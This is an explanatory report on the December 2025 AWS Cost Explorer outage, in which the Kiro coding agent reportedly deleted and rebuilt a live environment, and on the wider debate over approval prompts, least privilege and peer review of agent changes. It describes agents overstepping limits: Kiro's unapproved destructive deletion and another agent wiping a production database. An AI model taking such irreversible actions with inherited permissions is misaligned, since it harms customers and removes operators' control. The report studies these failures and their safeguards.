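# The Kiro AWS outage and the argument over human review of autonomous coding agents

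## December 2025: the outage and the human checks that could have stopped it

In mid-December 2025, a cost-tracking service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, went down in part of mainland China for about 13 hours. The Financial Times reported two months later that engineers had let Kiro, an AI system that Amazon makes and sells, change the service's live environment, and that Kiro had deleted the environment to rebuild it. Amazon replied that a person's mistake with access settings had caused the outage. The outage was small by cloud standards, but it gave journalists, engineers and security managers a concrete case for arguing over whether a human reviewer can keep systems like Kiro from doing damage.

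Kiro is an AI coding agent that writes code, runs commands and changes systems itself, whereas earlier assistants only suggested text. AWS released a preview on 14 July 2025. SiliconANGLE's *AWS launches Kiro* (2025) describes it as an integrated development environment, a program for writing and testing software, with AI agents built in. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* explains that Kiro turns a developer's plain-English description into a detailed specification and then into working code, documents and tests. When Kiro left preview, Swaminathan and Ilinca's *Kiro is generally available* presented that planning step as the product's main idea. By then, Kiro also ran in the terminal, where engineers type commands directly. Outside customers pay a monthly subscription, and Amazon's engineers also use Kiro on Amazon's own systems.

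The outage took down AWS Cost Explorer, which shows AWS customers what they are spending and how their usage changes over time. When it fails, customers lose their view of the bill, but their websites and databases keep running. Cost Explorer is still a production system, meaning a live system that customers use rather than a copy that developers use for testing.

An agent's mistakes are more serious in production because its commands take effect as soon as it runs them, without waiting for someone to copy them from a chat window. In a cloud, a single request can delete servers, databases and network settings. Fortune (2026) reported a case involving a different product, Anthropic's Claude Code. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a new website when the agent began to destroy the site's live environment, including a database with years of course data. Because of a small setup mistake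 on a new laptop, the automation could no longer distinguish the real system from the duplicates it was supposed to delete. AWS support helped him recover the data, and he later wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it both make and execute the changes.

### What each check puts in front of a person

The usual remedy is to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve a machine's actions before they take effect. The term covers several checks, which differ in who reviews the actions and what the reviewer sees.

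An approval prompt is an agent's request to its own operator for permission to act. In the terminal version of Kiro, the prompt appears when the agent tries to use a tool that the operator has not yet cleared. AWS's *Managing tool permissions* lists the choices as Yes, Trust and No. Yes allows the one action. Trust clears the tool for the rest of the session, including any uses already waiting in the same batch. The prompt comes just before the action, which is the best time for a check, but it goes to the person who set the task, who still believes the same things about the system and mostly wants the job finished.

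How often the prompt appears depends on the settings. In the terminal version, as AWS described it in March 2026, Kiro asked before doing anything except reading files. The editor version starts in Autopilot mode, in which the agent changes files immediately and the developer can review the changes afterwards. According to AWS's *Privacy and security*, commands in the editor need approval by default unless they match the developer's list of trusted commands, and adding a lone asterisk to that list lets every command run without approval.

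Two-person approval requires someone other than the operator to approve a change before it reaches production. This reviewer sees a request that contains what will change, where, and, if given, the reason. The reviewer is valuable mainly because they have had no earlier involvement in the change.

In code review, also called peer review, a colleague reads a code change before it is merged into the shared codebase. The colleague sees a diff, which shows the lines added and removed, and usually has time to think about it. Code review is the best of the checks for finding faults in a program's logic. It leaves a large gap with agents, though, because a command that an agent runs directly against a live system never becomes a proposed code change for a colleague to read.

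Kiro's Supervised mode resembles code review, but the reviewer is the agent's operator rather than a colleague. The agent pauses after each turn in which it has edited files and presents the edits as a diff, which the operator can accept or reject piece by piece. Kiro also has a button that reverts the agent's changes, but according to AWS's *Autopilot*, it restores files on the developer's own machine, so it would not bring back a deleted cloud environment.

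The remaining safeguard, least privilege, works without a person present when the agent acts. It means giving a person or program only the permissions its task needs. In AWS, this is usually done with a role, a named set of permissions that sets what a person or program may do in a cloud account. AWS checks the credentials on each request and rejects anything their role doesn't allow, even if the agent has made a mistake and a tired operator has missed it.

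AWS documents similar rules in Kiro's own settings, which can block actions such as publishing a software package or reading files that hold passwords. Those rules apply only to Kiro, while a role is part of the cloud account and restricts any program that uses its credentials, so the role is the stronger limit. AWS's *Security considerations* recommends credentials with minimal permissions for anyone who switches off Kiro's confirmation prompts, and tells users never to switch them off in production.

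Someone has to write the narrow role, and people tend to do this carelessly. LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026) reports that Kashif Nazir, a technical architect at the software company Cloudhouse, was less worried about insecure AI-written code than about "agents being handed permissions no one properly thought through".

### The outage, step by step

Amazon has published no timeline, so this account relies on what the Financial Times's sources said, as other outlets reported it, alongside Amazon's replies. *Incident 1442* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, dates the outage to 15 December but marks the date as approximate.

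Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes to a customer-facing system, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Nobody has said publicly what the changes were for. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* reports that Kiro was working autonomously when it came across a problem. A senior AWS employee, speaking of this outage and one other, said that engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention". Most likely, the engineers had assigned Kiro the entire repair.

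Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". Rebuilding a broken test environment from its written definition is often quicker than finding the fault, but doing this on a live system leaves customers without service until the rebuild is complete. The interruption to Cost Explorer lasted about 13 hours, and Amazon has also not explained why it took so long.

Amazon staff then wrote an internal postmortem, which described the event as an outage of AWS cost management features. The company also added safeguards, including staff training and what Amazon called "mandatory peer review for production access".

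Amazon accepts that the least-privilege check failed. Its whole defence, that user error and not AI caused the outage, rests on a misconfigured role that gave the engineer "broader permissions than expected". An AWS spokesperson said in an interview for a column of 24 February, *What really caused that AWS outage in December?* (2026), that engineers "thought that they had narrower privileges than they actually had." If that is right, the engineer was relying on a restriction that was not in place. Gizmodo's account differs slightly. It says the engineer had broader permissions than lower-ranking employees, which makes it sound as if the access came with seniority rather than from a configuration mistake, though the effect on the agent would have been the same.

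Kiro inherited its surplus permissions from the engineer using it. According to the Financial Times's sources, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions. The February column notes that most agentic systems work the same way. Developers can also give an agent their permissions unintentionally. AWS warns that when they sign in to Kiro through GitHub or Google, the agent may have access to any AWS credentials stored in their working environment. AWS's permission check then treats a request from the agent as a request from the engineer. Kiro could therefore delete a live environment because the engineer could, even if nobody at Amazon had decided that it should.

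The Decoder relays a report that the engineers did not need a second person's approval before making changes, although AWS would normally require it. Gizmodo instead says that Kiro normally requires two people to approve its proposals. That is probably a mistake, since the prompts in AWS's documentation go only to the operator, and the two-person rule looks like part of Amazon's own change process. Amazon has not disputed that the engineers could act without a second approval. Its later addition of mandatory peer review fits that account fairly well, because companies do not usually add a safeguard that was already compulsory. The existing rule may have covered only changes made through the standard release process, while an engineer with a broad enough role could change production directly without a second approval. That is an inference, as Amazon has not described how the exemption arose.

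Kiro's actions probably never went through code review. No outlet reports that a colleague reviewed anything beforehand, and if Kiro acted directly on the environment, there was no merge to review.

Public accounts conflict on whether Kiro asked for approval before it acted. AWS told several outlets that Kiro by default "requests authorization before taking any action", but it has not said publicly that the default was on that day. The claim is also slightly too broad, at least for the editor version as AWS documented it in March 2026, where the default Autopilot mode changed files without asking at each step. A command that deletes cloud resources would have triggered a prompt by default. The senior employee's phrase "without intervention" suggests that no prompt stopped the agent. The spokesperson's remarks to the February columnist suggest otherwise. In the columnist's paraphrase, the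 engineer's error was the misunderstanding about privileges, not "the approved system request", which implies that Kiro asked for approval and the engineer gave it.

If so, the wording of the question matters a lot. The columnist offers two versions. In one, Kiro asks to delete and recreate the environment and the engineer agrees, which would be plain user error. In the other, Kiro asks more vaguely about cleaning up the environment and making it faster, and the engineer casually says "Sure". The columnist finds the second version more likely, but that is a guess, and the documented prompt for a command displays the command itself. AWS does acknowledge that people may not get what they ask for. It warns that Kiro might shut down running servers when asked to "optimize" a customer's rented servers, or delete important configuration when asked to clean up old files.

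### One delete command under three safeguards

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. An engineer asks an agent to fix a cost dashboard that loads slowly. The agent proposes to delete the dashboard's environment and rebuild it, beginning with this command:

`aws cloudformation delete-stack --stack-name cost-dashboard`

CloudFormation is the AWS service that builds a set of cloud resources, called a stack, from a template. The command deletes the whole stack. It specifies the stack's name but not its account, so the same command will delete a test copy or the live service, depending on which credentials the agent is using.

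The first safeguard is a narrow role, which lets the engineer read and update resources in the live account but not delete them. If the agent sends the delete command, AWS refuses it and returns an error. The dashboard is still slow, and the agent may try something else that the role permits, perhaps something harmful on a smaller scale. But the environment survives, even if the engineer is away. This protection depends on the role being as narrow as people think it is, and according to Amazon, it was not in December.

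When an engineer has a broad role and an approval prompt, the agent shows the command and waits for an answer. An engineer who knows that the credentials are live should reject the command. But one who believes that they reach only a test copy, or that the role cannot delete anything important, has every reason to approve it, and the prompt does nothing to correct that belief.

An engineer can also remove the approval prompt in advance by trusting an earlier command. In the terminal version that AWS documented in May 2026, an operator can trust one of four things: the exact command, the command and its subcommand with any arguments, the base command with anything after it, or every command. Suppose the agent first asks to run `aws cloudformation describe-stacks`, which only lists existing stacks, and the engineer, tired of prompts, trusts it at the second level. Going by AWS's own example,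 that approves everything beginning with `aws cloudformation`, so the delete command then runs without a prompt. In the March 2026 documentation, the engineer could only trust the whole tool for the session. AWS advises users who work with production resources to take the agent's AWS tool off the trusted list, which helps only if they know they are working with production resources.

Under two-person approval, the broad role remains, but a colleague must approve the deletion. If the request reads "delete and rebuild cost-dashboard, live account, China", the colleague needs no knowledge of AI to ask why fixing a slow page requires deleting the service. They also have not spent the afternoon believing that this was a test account. Most of that advantage is lost if the request reads "apply the agent's fix", because approval then depends on how much the colleague trusts the engineer. The rule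 also takes up a second person's time for every change, though dangerous ones are rare.

For the error Amazon describes, a false belief about permissions, the narrow role would have stopped the deletion, and a colleague probably would have too. The prompt could have stopped it only if the word "delete" had made the engineer check. When a task requires the power to delete, however, no role can take that power away, so preventing a mistaken deletion depends on a person understanding what the agent is about to do.

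### What Amazon confirms, what staff allege and what stays open

Amazon confirms that a misconfigured role interrupted Cost Explorer in December and that peer review for production access became mandatory afterwards. It says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption and that its computing, storage, database and AI services were unaffected. It also implicitly concedes that an AI tool was involved by calling the involvement a "coincidence", as Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* and others report.

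Amazon's published statement does not describe what Kiro did. The February column opens by reporting that AWS had confirmed the deletion for the first time, but it does not quote AWS confirming it. Still, Kiro very probably did delete the environment. Amazon disputed the Financial Times's account of the cause of the outage and called the report of a second AWS incident "entirely false", but it did not deny the deletion.

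Unnamed employees are the source for the 13-hour duration, for the claim that agents had the same permissions as operators, and for the claim that there was no second approver. Amazon called the interruption "brief" in its statement and gave no duration. The employees seem to have been well placed, and Amazon added the safeguards one would expect if they were right. Still, the public knows their accounts only through a newspaper's summary, and the retellings do not always match. The Decoder attributes the disputed second incident to another Amazon tool, Amazon Q Developer, while Gizmodo attributes it to Kiro. The news-agency text in The Standard places both outages in December, but The Decoder dates them only to "in recent months".

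The most specific technical account comes from outside Amazon. Corey Quinn, who consults on AWS bills and writes a newsletter about AWS, states in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026) that Kiro "executed a CloudFormation teardown-and-replace in a production environment". He gives no source, but refers to a piece he wrote for The Register in February. LowEndBox's *The New Reality* reproduces a passage from a Register editorial, apparently the same piece, in which the writer reconstructs the incident from Reddit posts, comments on the incident and Amazon's statement, and concludes that the user was in a production environment by mistake. The reconstruction is plausible, because CloudFormation sometimes replaces a resource instead of modifying it, and an engineer who had mistaken the environment could easily have mistaken the permissions too. But it is Quinn's reconstruction,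 and neither Amazon nor the Financial Times's sources, as relayed, mention CloudFormation.

Quinn also disputes the extent of the outage. Amazon said in its published post that the outage affected one of its 39 geographic Regions, the clusters of data centres that make up its cloud. In its statement to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* and other outlets, it specified one of its two Regions in mainland China. Quinn says Cost Explorer went down for the entire China partition, a group of Regions that AWS runs separately from the rest. Both accounts could be true if the service for the whole partition ran from a single Region, but no public document says whether it did.

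Amazon has never released its internal postmortem, which would presumably answer most of these questions, including what the original task was, what the exact command was and why recovery took half a day. When the February columnist asked AWS what Kiro had requested and how the engineer had replied, the company would not say, so nobody outside Amazon can tell whether the approval prompt failed in December or never appeared.

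## February 2026: user error or AI error

Amazon published its response to the Financial Times on Friday 20 February 2026, within a day of the story. By then the story had spent seven hours at the top of Techmeme, a news aggregator followed closely in the technology industry, according to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*. The newspaper's article had already included Amazon's main defence, "user error, not AI error", and the company's post mostly repeated it more forcefully. The post also put Amazon's reasons in one place, which makes them easier to test.

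### Amazon's argument

In its post, Amazon blamed the outage on a misconfigured role and called this "the same issue that could occur with any developer tool" or with a manual action. If that is right, Kiro just happened to be the tool in use that day. On the impact, Amazon pointed out that one service had failed in one Region and that no customer had inquired about it.

The second claim doesn't support the first, since a minor outage and a major one can have the same cause. The lack of inquiries isn't strong evidence even of the outage's size, because a customer who finds a spending chart missing may check again the next day. Still, hardly anyone disputes that the outage was minor. The senior AWS employee who criticised the company to the Financial Times called the two outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

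In its claim about the cause, Amazon conflates the user's error with the role's configuration. In the version of the statement it gave The Register, quoted in PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*, it specified "user (AWS employee) error". That rules out a customer but doesn't identify the employee. The engineer who ran Kiro may not have been the person who set up the role. If they were different people, "user error" is a harsh name for the engineer's only known mistake, which was a wrong belief about their own access.

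flyingpenguin's *AWS in Panic Mode to Coverup AI Caused Outage* calls Amazon's post a "non-denial denial" and argues that it confirms the core of the newspaper's story while playing it down. That is largely fair regarding the December outage, which the post never denies. The word "misconfigured" is also somewhat doubtful. According to the newspaper's sources, AWS policy let agents inherit their operators' permissions, so that part of the setup worked as AWS intended. The engineer's own role could still have been broader than anyone intended. Amazon's explanation covers the mistake in the role but omits the policy that gave the agent the same permissions.

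The remedy is hard to match to the diagnosis because "mandatory peer review for production access" could mean two things. It could mean that a colleague must now approve an engineer's access to a live system, which would be a sensible response to a badly configured role. It could also mean that a colleague must approve each change. In that case Amazon was also guarding against a bad decision by someone with the correct permissions, and its account of December describes no such decision. Quinn, the AWS billing consultant, describes the rule as peer review of AI-generated production changes, which is narrower than anything Amazon wrote.

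Amazon denied that the new safeguards implied anything serious. It said that it reviews incidents through an internal process called Correction of Error, whatever their effect on customers, and that it added the safeguards because it insists on learning from such incidents. That explanation is believable, since companies do tighten rules after small failures. The safeguards do not amount to an admission that Kiro was at fault.

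### The second incident

The Financial Times had reported two outages involving AI tools, and Amazon at first referred to two as well. It told the newspaper that user error was the cause "in both instances", a statement repeated in Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims*. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* reported that Amazon also said the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". A statement that AWS sent to TechRadar and other outlets described one "brief event" but listed safeguards adopted "following these events". In its post of 20 February, Amazon referred to only one event and called the claim that a second had affected AWS "entirely false".

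After GeekWire published its story, an AWS spokesperson explained the difference, saying that the second event had happened, but in a part of Amazon outside AWS.

That detail makes the statements compatible. An incident in another part of Amazon could easily leave AWS's customer-facing services unaffected, and a newspaper that placed it inside AWS would be wrong. Amazon disputed where the incident happened but did not withdraw its earlier acknowledgement of a second incident involving an AI tool.

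The wording is still odd. If the event happened outside AWS, it would have been more natural to say so than to say that it affected no customer-facing AWS service, which sounds like a description of an internal AWS system. The newspaper's source, a senior AWS employee, said "we've already seen at least two production outages", although "we" may well have meant Amazon as a whole. A reader who saw only the February post would probably conclude that the second incident never happened, but Amazon had told reporters that it did.

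The argument about human review depends little on which division had the outage. Three employees told the Financial Times that the earlier incident involved Amazon Q Developer, the coding assistant Amazon relied on before Kiro, and Techzine relays that the engineers in both cases needed no second person's approval. If so, Amazon had already had an outage without that check before the Kiro deletion. That makes "coincidence" a less convincing explanation, but two incidents are very few, and Amazon has not said what broke in the earlier one. Techzine calls Q Developer a chatbot that helps engineers write code, so an engineer may have carried out its advice by hand. However, the senior employee's remark about letting the AI resolve an issue "without intervention" suggests that the tool acted more autonomously.

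### What the critics charged

Quinn accused Amazon of sacrificing its engineers' reputations to protect an AI product, in a February column in The Register and again on his own site in March. In the column, which LowEndBox excerpts, he compared the company's response to "a hostage note written by someone protecting their captor".

His best evidence is a comparison with how AWS usually responds to outages. After an ordinary one, he writes, the company posts a terse notice on its status page and, if the outage was serious, a summary of what went wrong. He could not recall AWS ever publishing a demand that the Financial Times correct its coverage of a routine disruption. Amazon published such a demand when the newspaper linked an outage to AI, and another three weeks later over its retail outages.

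Amazon had a commercial reason to object, since it sells Kiro to the same customers who were reading about the outage. LowEndBox's writer expects other companies to behave the same way, because a company that has promoted its AI as extremely capable finds it awkward to call the AI faulty. Blaming an engineer is easier, since everyone already accepts that people make mistakes.

All of this is evidence about Amazon's motive, and a company with a motive to deny something can still be right. Amazon would have wanted to publish the same post if the role really had been the only cause. It also doesn't always blame its staff. Engadget notes that Amazon attributed a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025, which disrupted Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo, among others, to a bug in its own automation software. Quinn could reply that Amazon wasn't selling that software as an AI engineer. But he writes that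 he doesn't consider AI coding tools uniquely dangerous, or Amazon's outages unusually frequent or severe. He argues that a healthy company would have accepted that its tool contributed and then said what it was changing, and Amazon did say what it was changing.

Quinn's more practical objection is that peer review requires enough people to do it, and Amazon has laid off thousands of employees while pressing the rest to use AI. He likens this to "firing the lifeguards and then blaming the swimmers for drowning." He gives no figures for the team behind Cost Explorer, so his column doesn't establish whether that team was short of reviewers. His general point still holds, and Amazon announced the rule without saying who would do the reviewing.

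The Guardian also quoted outside experts on the outage, including Michał Woźniak, who blogs as rysiek. Two days later, in *Entirely Foreseeable AWS Outages*, rysiek (2026) repeated his comment to the newspaper that Amazon points to AI when AI is useful to it. He gave the example of layoffs framed as replacing engineers with AI, and contrasted this with the company calling an AI tool's involvement in an outage a coincidence. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but like Quinn's charge, it concerns Amazon's candour and does not establish what caused the outage.

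Woźniak also makes a technical argument that does bear on the cause. He treats Kiro as one more tool for managing servers automatically, like the established programs Ansible, Salt Stack and Puppet. Those programs have bugs, but they generally behave the same way each time, so engineers can test them, find a bug and prove that they have fixed it. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, which Woźniak considers the last thing a systems engineer should want in a tool that manages production. He adds that AWS's infrastructure is already too complex for anyone to understand fully, and that using a poorly understood agent makes surprises more likely.

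The October outage counts against this argument, because conventional automation caused it and it did far more damage than the Kiro outage. Randomness may also be the wrong thing to worry about. Even if Kiro always gave the same answer to the same problem, an engineer who had never given it that problem would not know that the answer was deletion. The more important difference is that Ansible follows steps somebody wrote, while an engineer can give Kiro a goal and leave it to find the steps. Woźniak's argument is stronger when it rests on this difference, which Amazon's explanation leaves out.

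### Would a person have deleted the environment?

A role that was too broad explains how Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it did so. Amazon's statement that the same thing "could occur" with a manual action is true in the sense that AWS would have accepted the same command from a person with the same role. Amazon's post doesn't address whether a person would have been likely to send that command.

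Engineers can take down live systems by hand, for example by carrying out a reasonable plan wrongly and shutting down more servers than intended. According to the Financial Times's account, Kiro carried out its plan correctly, but the plan itself was bad. A limit on how many servers can be shut down at once would catch the engineer's mistake, but catching a bad plan requires a person or system that can recognise it as bad.

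Amazon's claim that its engineers thought they had narrower privileges makes the comparison harder for the company to defend. That belief is fairly safe when an engineer works by hand, because someone who doesn't intend to delete a live service won't type the command to delete it unless they slip, whatever their role allows. It becomes dangerous when the engineer hands the work to an agent that picks its own commands and relies on the role's permissions to block the bad ones. So on Amazon's own account, the mistake about permissions mattered much more because an agent was doing the work.

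Amazon could still be right in two ways. First, CloudFormation sometimes replaces a resource when an engineer has asked only for a change. If the deletion was such a replacement, as Quinn's reconstruction has it, an engineer might have triggered it without any AI. Second, the engineer may have mistaken the live environment for a test copy, which is also part of Quinn's reconstruction. People routinely delete and rebuild test copies, and even Woźniak accepts that rebuilding a production environment can be a valid strategy in specific circumstances. An engineer who thought the environment was a test copy might well have made the same choice as Kiro.

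If the engineer knew that the system was live, a person working by hand would probably have been much less likely than the agent to delete it. If the engineer didn't know, the difference is smaller and may disappear. The *Incident 1442* entry in the AI Incident Database doesn't help to establish whether the engineer knew. Its description records Amazon's objection, while a classification assigned by software lists AI as the main cause, but that label reflects whatever the news reports present as the cause.

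The most useful evidence would be Kiro's record of the session, which would show whether the engineer asked for a repair or a rebuild, what information Kiro had about the environment, and whether anyone approved the deletion. Amazon could then give a group of engineers the same fault and information, ask each for a plan, and run Kiro on the same problem many times, since its answers vary. If Kiro proposed deletion in half its runs and one engineer in fifty did, the claim that any manual action could have done the same would be technically true but quite misleading. If the rates were similar, the results would largely vindicate Amazon.

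Amazon also told The Register that it had "not seen compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools", a remark quoted in Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*. Incident rates are the right thing to compare. A reader commenting under the Tom's Hardware story made the same point, saying that self-driving cars need only be better than the average human. But Amazon's claim means little without the number of changes that people and agents each made, which Amazon did not give with the claim.

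Suppose, for illustration, that engineers working by hand cause one outage in every 5,000 production changes, and that agents have made 5,000 changes so far. Amazon should expect one outage from the agents if they are as safe as people, and two if they are twice as risky. Even in the second case, there is about a 41 per cent chance of seeing one outage or none, assuming outages are independent of one another. Amazon could therefore honestly report no compelling evidence of greater risk while using agents that were twice as risky as its staff. Agents that get mostly easy tasks will also look safer than they are.

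### What each diagnosis asks of a human reviewer

Engadget quotes Amazon as telling the Financial Times that the December outage was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". Both seem to have been necessary for the outage. Kiro was free to choose its own method, and the role had broad enough permissions for Kiro to carry it out. Had either been different, Cost Explorer would probably have stayed up. The dispute over the label is therefore partly about which of the two to fix, and the fixes require different things of people.

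If the role was the problem, the most important human judgement comes before the agent starts work, when someone decides what the engineer and the agent may do and, ideally, someone else checks that decision. This fits AWS's statement to CRN that users "need to configure which actions Kiro can take". It is also the least disruptive answer for Amazon, because Kiro can keep working unattended, which is much of its appeal. But a role can look fine to the person who wrote it. In December the engineers were wrong about what their role allowed, so a useful review would have to compare the role's permissions with what its holder believes they are.

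If Woźniak is right, agents should have less autonomy. He would keep them out of production management altogether. A milder version would let Kiro investigate the fault and write a repair plan, which a person would read and a conventional tool would then carry out. The engineer would still get help with the diagnosis, but someone would have to read every plan, including the great majority that are harmless, and the company would lose much of the time it hoped to save.

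A second approver would help under either diagnosis, because a colleague can stop a bad plan whether it came from an engineer or from Kiro, and may also notice that the role is too broad. That may be why Amazon could adopt peer review without conceding any fault in Kiro. The other safeguard it named was staff training. Neither safeguard limits what Kiro may do on its own once an engineer has access.

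## Late February 2026: the gap in peer review of AI-generated code

In the week after Amazon's reply, the reporter Beth Pariseau argued in TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* that the missing second approver in December was not unusual. She wrote that AWS engineers were "far from alone in not always peer-reviewing AI-generated code". If she is right, other companies could have the same accident, so it matters less whether Amazon blames the engineer or Kiro. Pariseau relied on a developer survey and interviews with an engineer and two analysts, who don't quite agree about what went wrong.

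Kyler Middleton, a principal software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, questioned the engineers' access, saying that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production at all and that such access, "AI or not", probably calls for peer review. Under this standard, which is stricter than Amazon's, even a correctly configured role should not let one person delete a live service alone. The rule would slow urgent repairs, though "generally" leaves some room for them.

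An earlier AWS incident in the article fits Middleton's diagnosis better than it fits the headline. In 2025 someone planted malicious instructions in the Amazon Q extension for a popular code editor. AWS traced the breach to an "inappropriately scoped" access token, another credential that allowed more than its job required.

James Andersen, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, said that some of his clients were struggling with what they call "lazy engineering", though he was not referring to AWS specifically. "Lazy" seems the wrong word, since he describes developers who are under pressure to deliver faster and give the AI "a bit too much latitude". The resulting code passes a unit test, which checks one small piece in isolation, but works badly with the rest of the system. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) offers some evidence for this pattern, reporting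 that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, found that human reviewers would have rejected half of the AI solutions that passed a prominent coding test. Andersen partly blamed the industry's inexperience, but expected developers at least to keep to their usual peer reviews and testing plans.

Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester Research, was more worried about the safeguards. He said AI guardrails (the instructions and AI-based checks meant to keep these tools within limits) are "suggestions rather than hard boundaries", and he wanted traditional testing alongside them. He also expected AI-generated code to overwhelm human testers, who would turn to AI to keep up, and he expected this to lead to more outages in which "the AI broke it".

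AWS's security staff accept much of this. The company's *Balancing speed and safety*, a set of recommended controls for coding agents, separates checks that give the same result every time from checks that depend on a model's judgement. The written rules that Kiro loads at the start of a session are the second kind, and AWS concedes that they make secure choices more likely but don't guarantee them. A scan that halts a release when it finds a forbidden setting and a role with narrow permissions are both hard boundaries in Cornwall's sense.

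### The survey behind the claim

Pariseau's evidence that the gap is common comes from SonarSource (now Sonar), which sells the code-scanning tool SonarQube. TechTarget reports that among 1,100 developers, 96 per cent don't trust AI code to be functionally correct, but only 48 per cent always check it before committing it to the project's history.

The original questions make the contrast less stark. For its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), Sonar asked 1,149 people online in October 2025 how far they agreed with a series of statements. Only 4 per cent completely agreed that they trust AI code to be functionally correct. The other 96 per cent included people who somewhat agreed, which is why Sonar writes that developers don't "fully" trust the code, but TechTarget left out the word "fully".

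For the statement "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it", 48 per cent completely agreed, 27 per cent somewhat agreed and 14 per cent disagreed. Those who somewhat agreed presumably check most of the time. On both trust and checking, Sonar counted only the strongest answer as a yes, which maximises the reported distrust and minimises the reported checking. A gap remains even if partial agreement counts as a yes, because a quarter of respondents did not agree even somewhat that they always check.

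Every respondent in the survey had used AI at work within the past year, and 62 per cent worked in the technology sector. Fifteen per cent only managed developers, so it is unclear what they meant by checking their own code before committing it.

Sonar also has an interest in the result. In its press release, Sonar (2026) calls itself "the trust and verification layer for AI code", and the survey report has a chapter presenting SonarQube as essential. According to that chapter, developers who don't use SonarQube are 80 per cent more likely to report that AI has led to more frequent outages. Companies that buy a code scanner may well be more careful in other ways, so this doesn't establish that the scanner helped. Still, Sonar isn't alone in seeing a problem. In the press release, it takes the term "verification debt", meaning unchecked AI code, from Werner Vogels, the chief technology officer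 of AWS.

Sonar asked developers about checking their own work, so the 48 per cent figure doesn't measure peer review, which is the bigger problem for Pariseau's argument. A colleague may catch a mistake that a developer didn't check for, and even code that its developer checked line by line may have no other reviewer.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) has since measured the gap more directly, using 33,596 pull requests (proposed code changes) that coding agents had opened on the code-hosting site GitHub. About 61 per cent received no review, and a person took part in reviewing only about 16 per cent.

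Pull requests written by people went without human review almost as often as those written by agents. In repositories that contained both kinds, a person took part in reviewing 30 per cent of agents' pull requests and 31 per cent of people's. However, about a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with less than 2 per cent on people's. So Pariseau was right that missing peer review is common, at least in open-source software, but it isn't peculiar to AI-generated code.

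### Code that waits and commands that don't

All of this evidence concerns code that someone could read before it took effect. Kiro's reported deletion in December was a direct action on a live system, so a team could review every line of AI-generated code and still lose a service this way.

Amazon has relied on much the same distinction. Asked about the retail outages of March 2026, its spokesperson Maxine Tagay said one incident was related to AI but none involved AI-generated code, according to IT Brew's *What to do about troubles with AI-generated code*. Both statements can be true if the AI contributed without writing the code.

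The survey therefore can't support the claim that the December outage reflects a common habit, because Sonar didn't ask how often developers let an agent change a live system without a second person's approval. Nolan quotes an anonymous Amazon engineer who says that people rely on AI so much that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". But this is one person's account and, like the survey, it is about code rather than changes to live systems.

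Middleton's argument holds up best, because it was about commands in production from the start and doesn't depend on the survey. Andersen's explanation holds up in part. Pressure to deliver could lead an engineer to hand a whole repair to an agent, just as it leads engineers to skip reviews, although nobody has reported that the Cost Explorer engineers were in a hurry. His example of code that passes its unit test and fails later doesn't describe the outage.

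Cornwall's distinction between suggestions and boundaries applies even more to actions than to code, since there may be no later stage at which to catch a bad command. His remedy is harder to apply to actions, because testers can run new code before release, but an agent's commands reach a live environment untested unless the company adds a test, for example by making the agent rehearse a rebuild on a copy first.

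Companies can also make infrastructure changes through code, which removes much of the difference between reviewing code and reviewing commands. An engineer or an agent edits a template that describes the environment, a colleague reviews the edit, and an automated system applies it. AWS recommends scanning these templates before deployment and requiring human approval twice, once after the security scans and again before production. It also recommends giving each connector between an agent and outside tools its own restricted credential rather than the developer's. When changes are made this way, a deletion would appear as an edit for somebody to read, and the research on code review would apply to it fairly directly. This works only if the agent has no other route to the live system, which returns to Middleton's point about access.

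### How quickly the reading piles up

Even a company that wants a colleague to read every change may not have enough reviewers. AWS notes that one agent can open dozens of pull requests in an afternoon.

The most detailed measurements from 2026 come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at one mid-sized software firm. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer had set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025. The median pull request had also grown, from 35 changed lines to 61.

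A rough estimate of the review time assumes that every pull request is median-sized and that a reviewer needs ten minutes to understand what a change is for, then reads 200 lines an hour. At that rate, reviewing one developer's monthly output took about 7 hours in early 2025 (21 pull requests at 20.5 minutes each) and about 21 hours by April 2026 (44 at 28.3 minutes each). The later figure is nearly five hours a week, which is a lot but still possible. A reviewer who still spent only 7 hours a month would have just under ten minutes per change, and would spend all of it working out the purpose without reading any code.

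If the developer's agent opens 24 such pull requests in one afternoon, reviewing them takes more than 11 hours. If it does this on each of 20 working days, its monthly output takes about 226 hours to review, more than the 160 hours a colleague works in a month. The reading speed is a guess, but doubling it only lowers the total to about 153 hours, because the ten minutes of preparation for each pull request stay the same.

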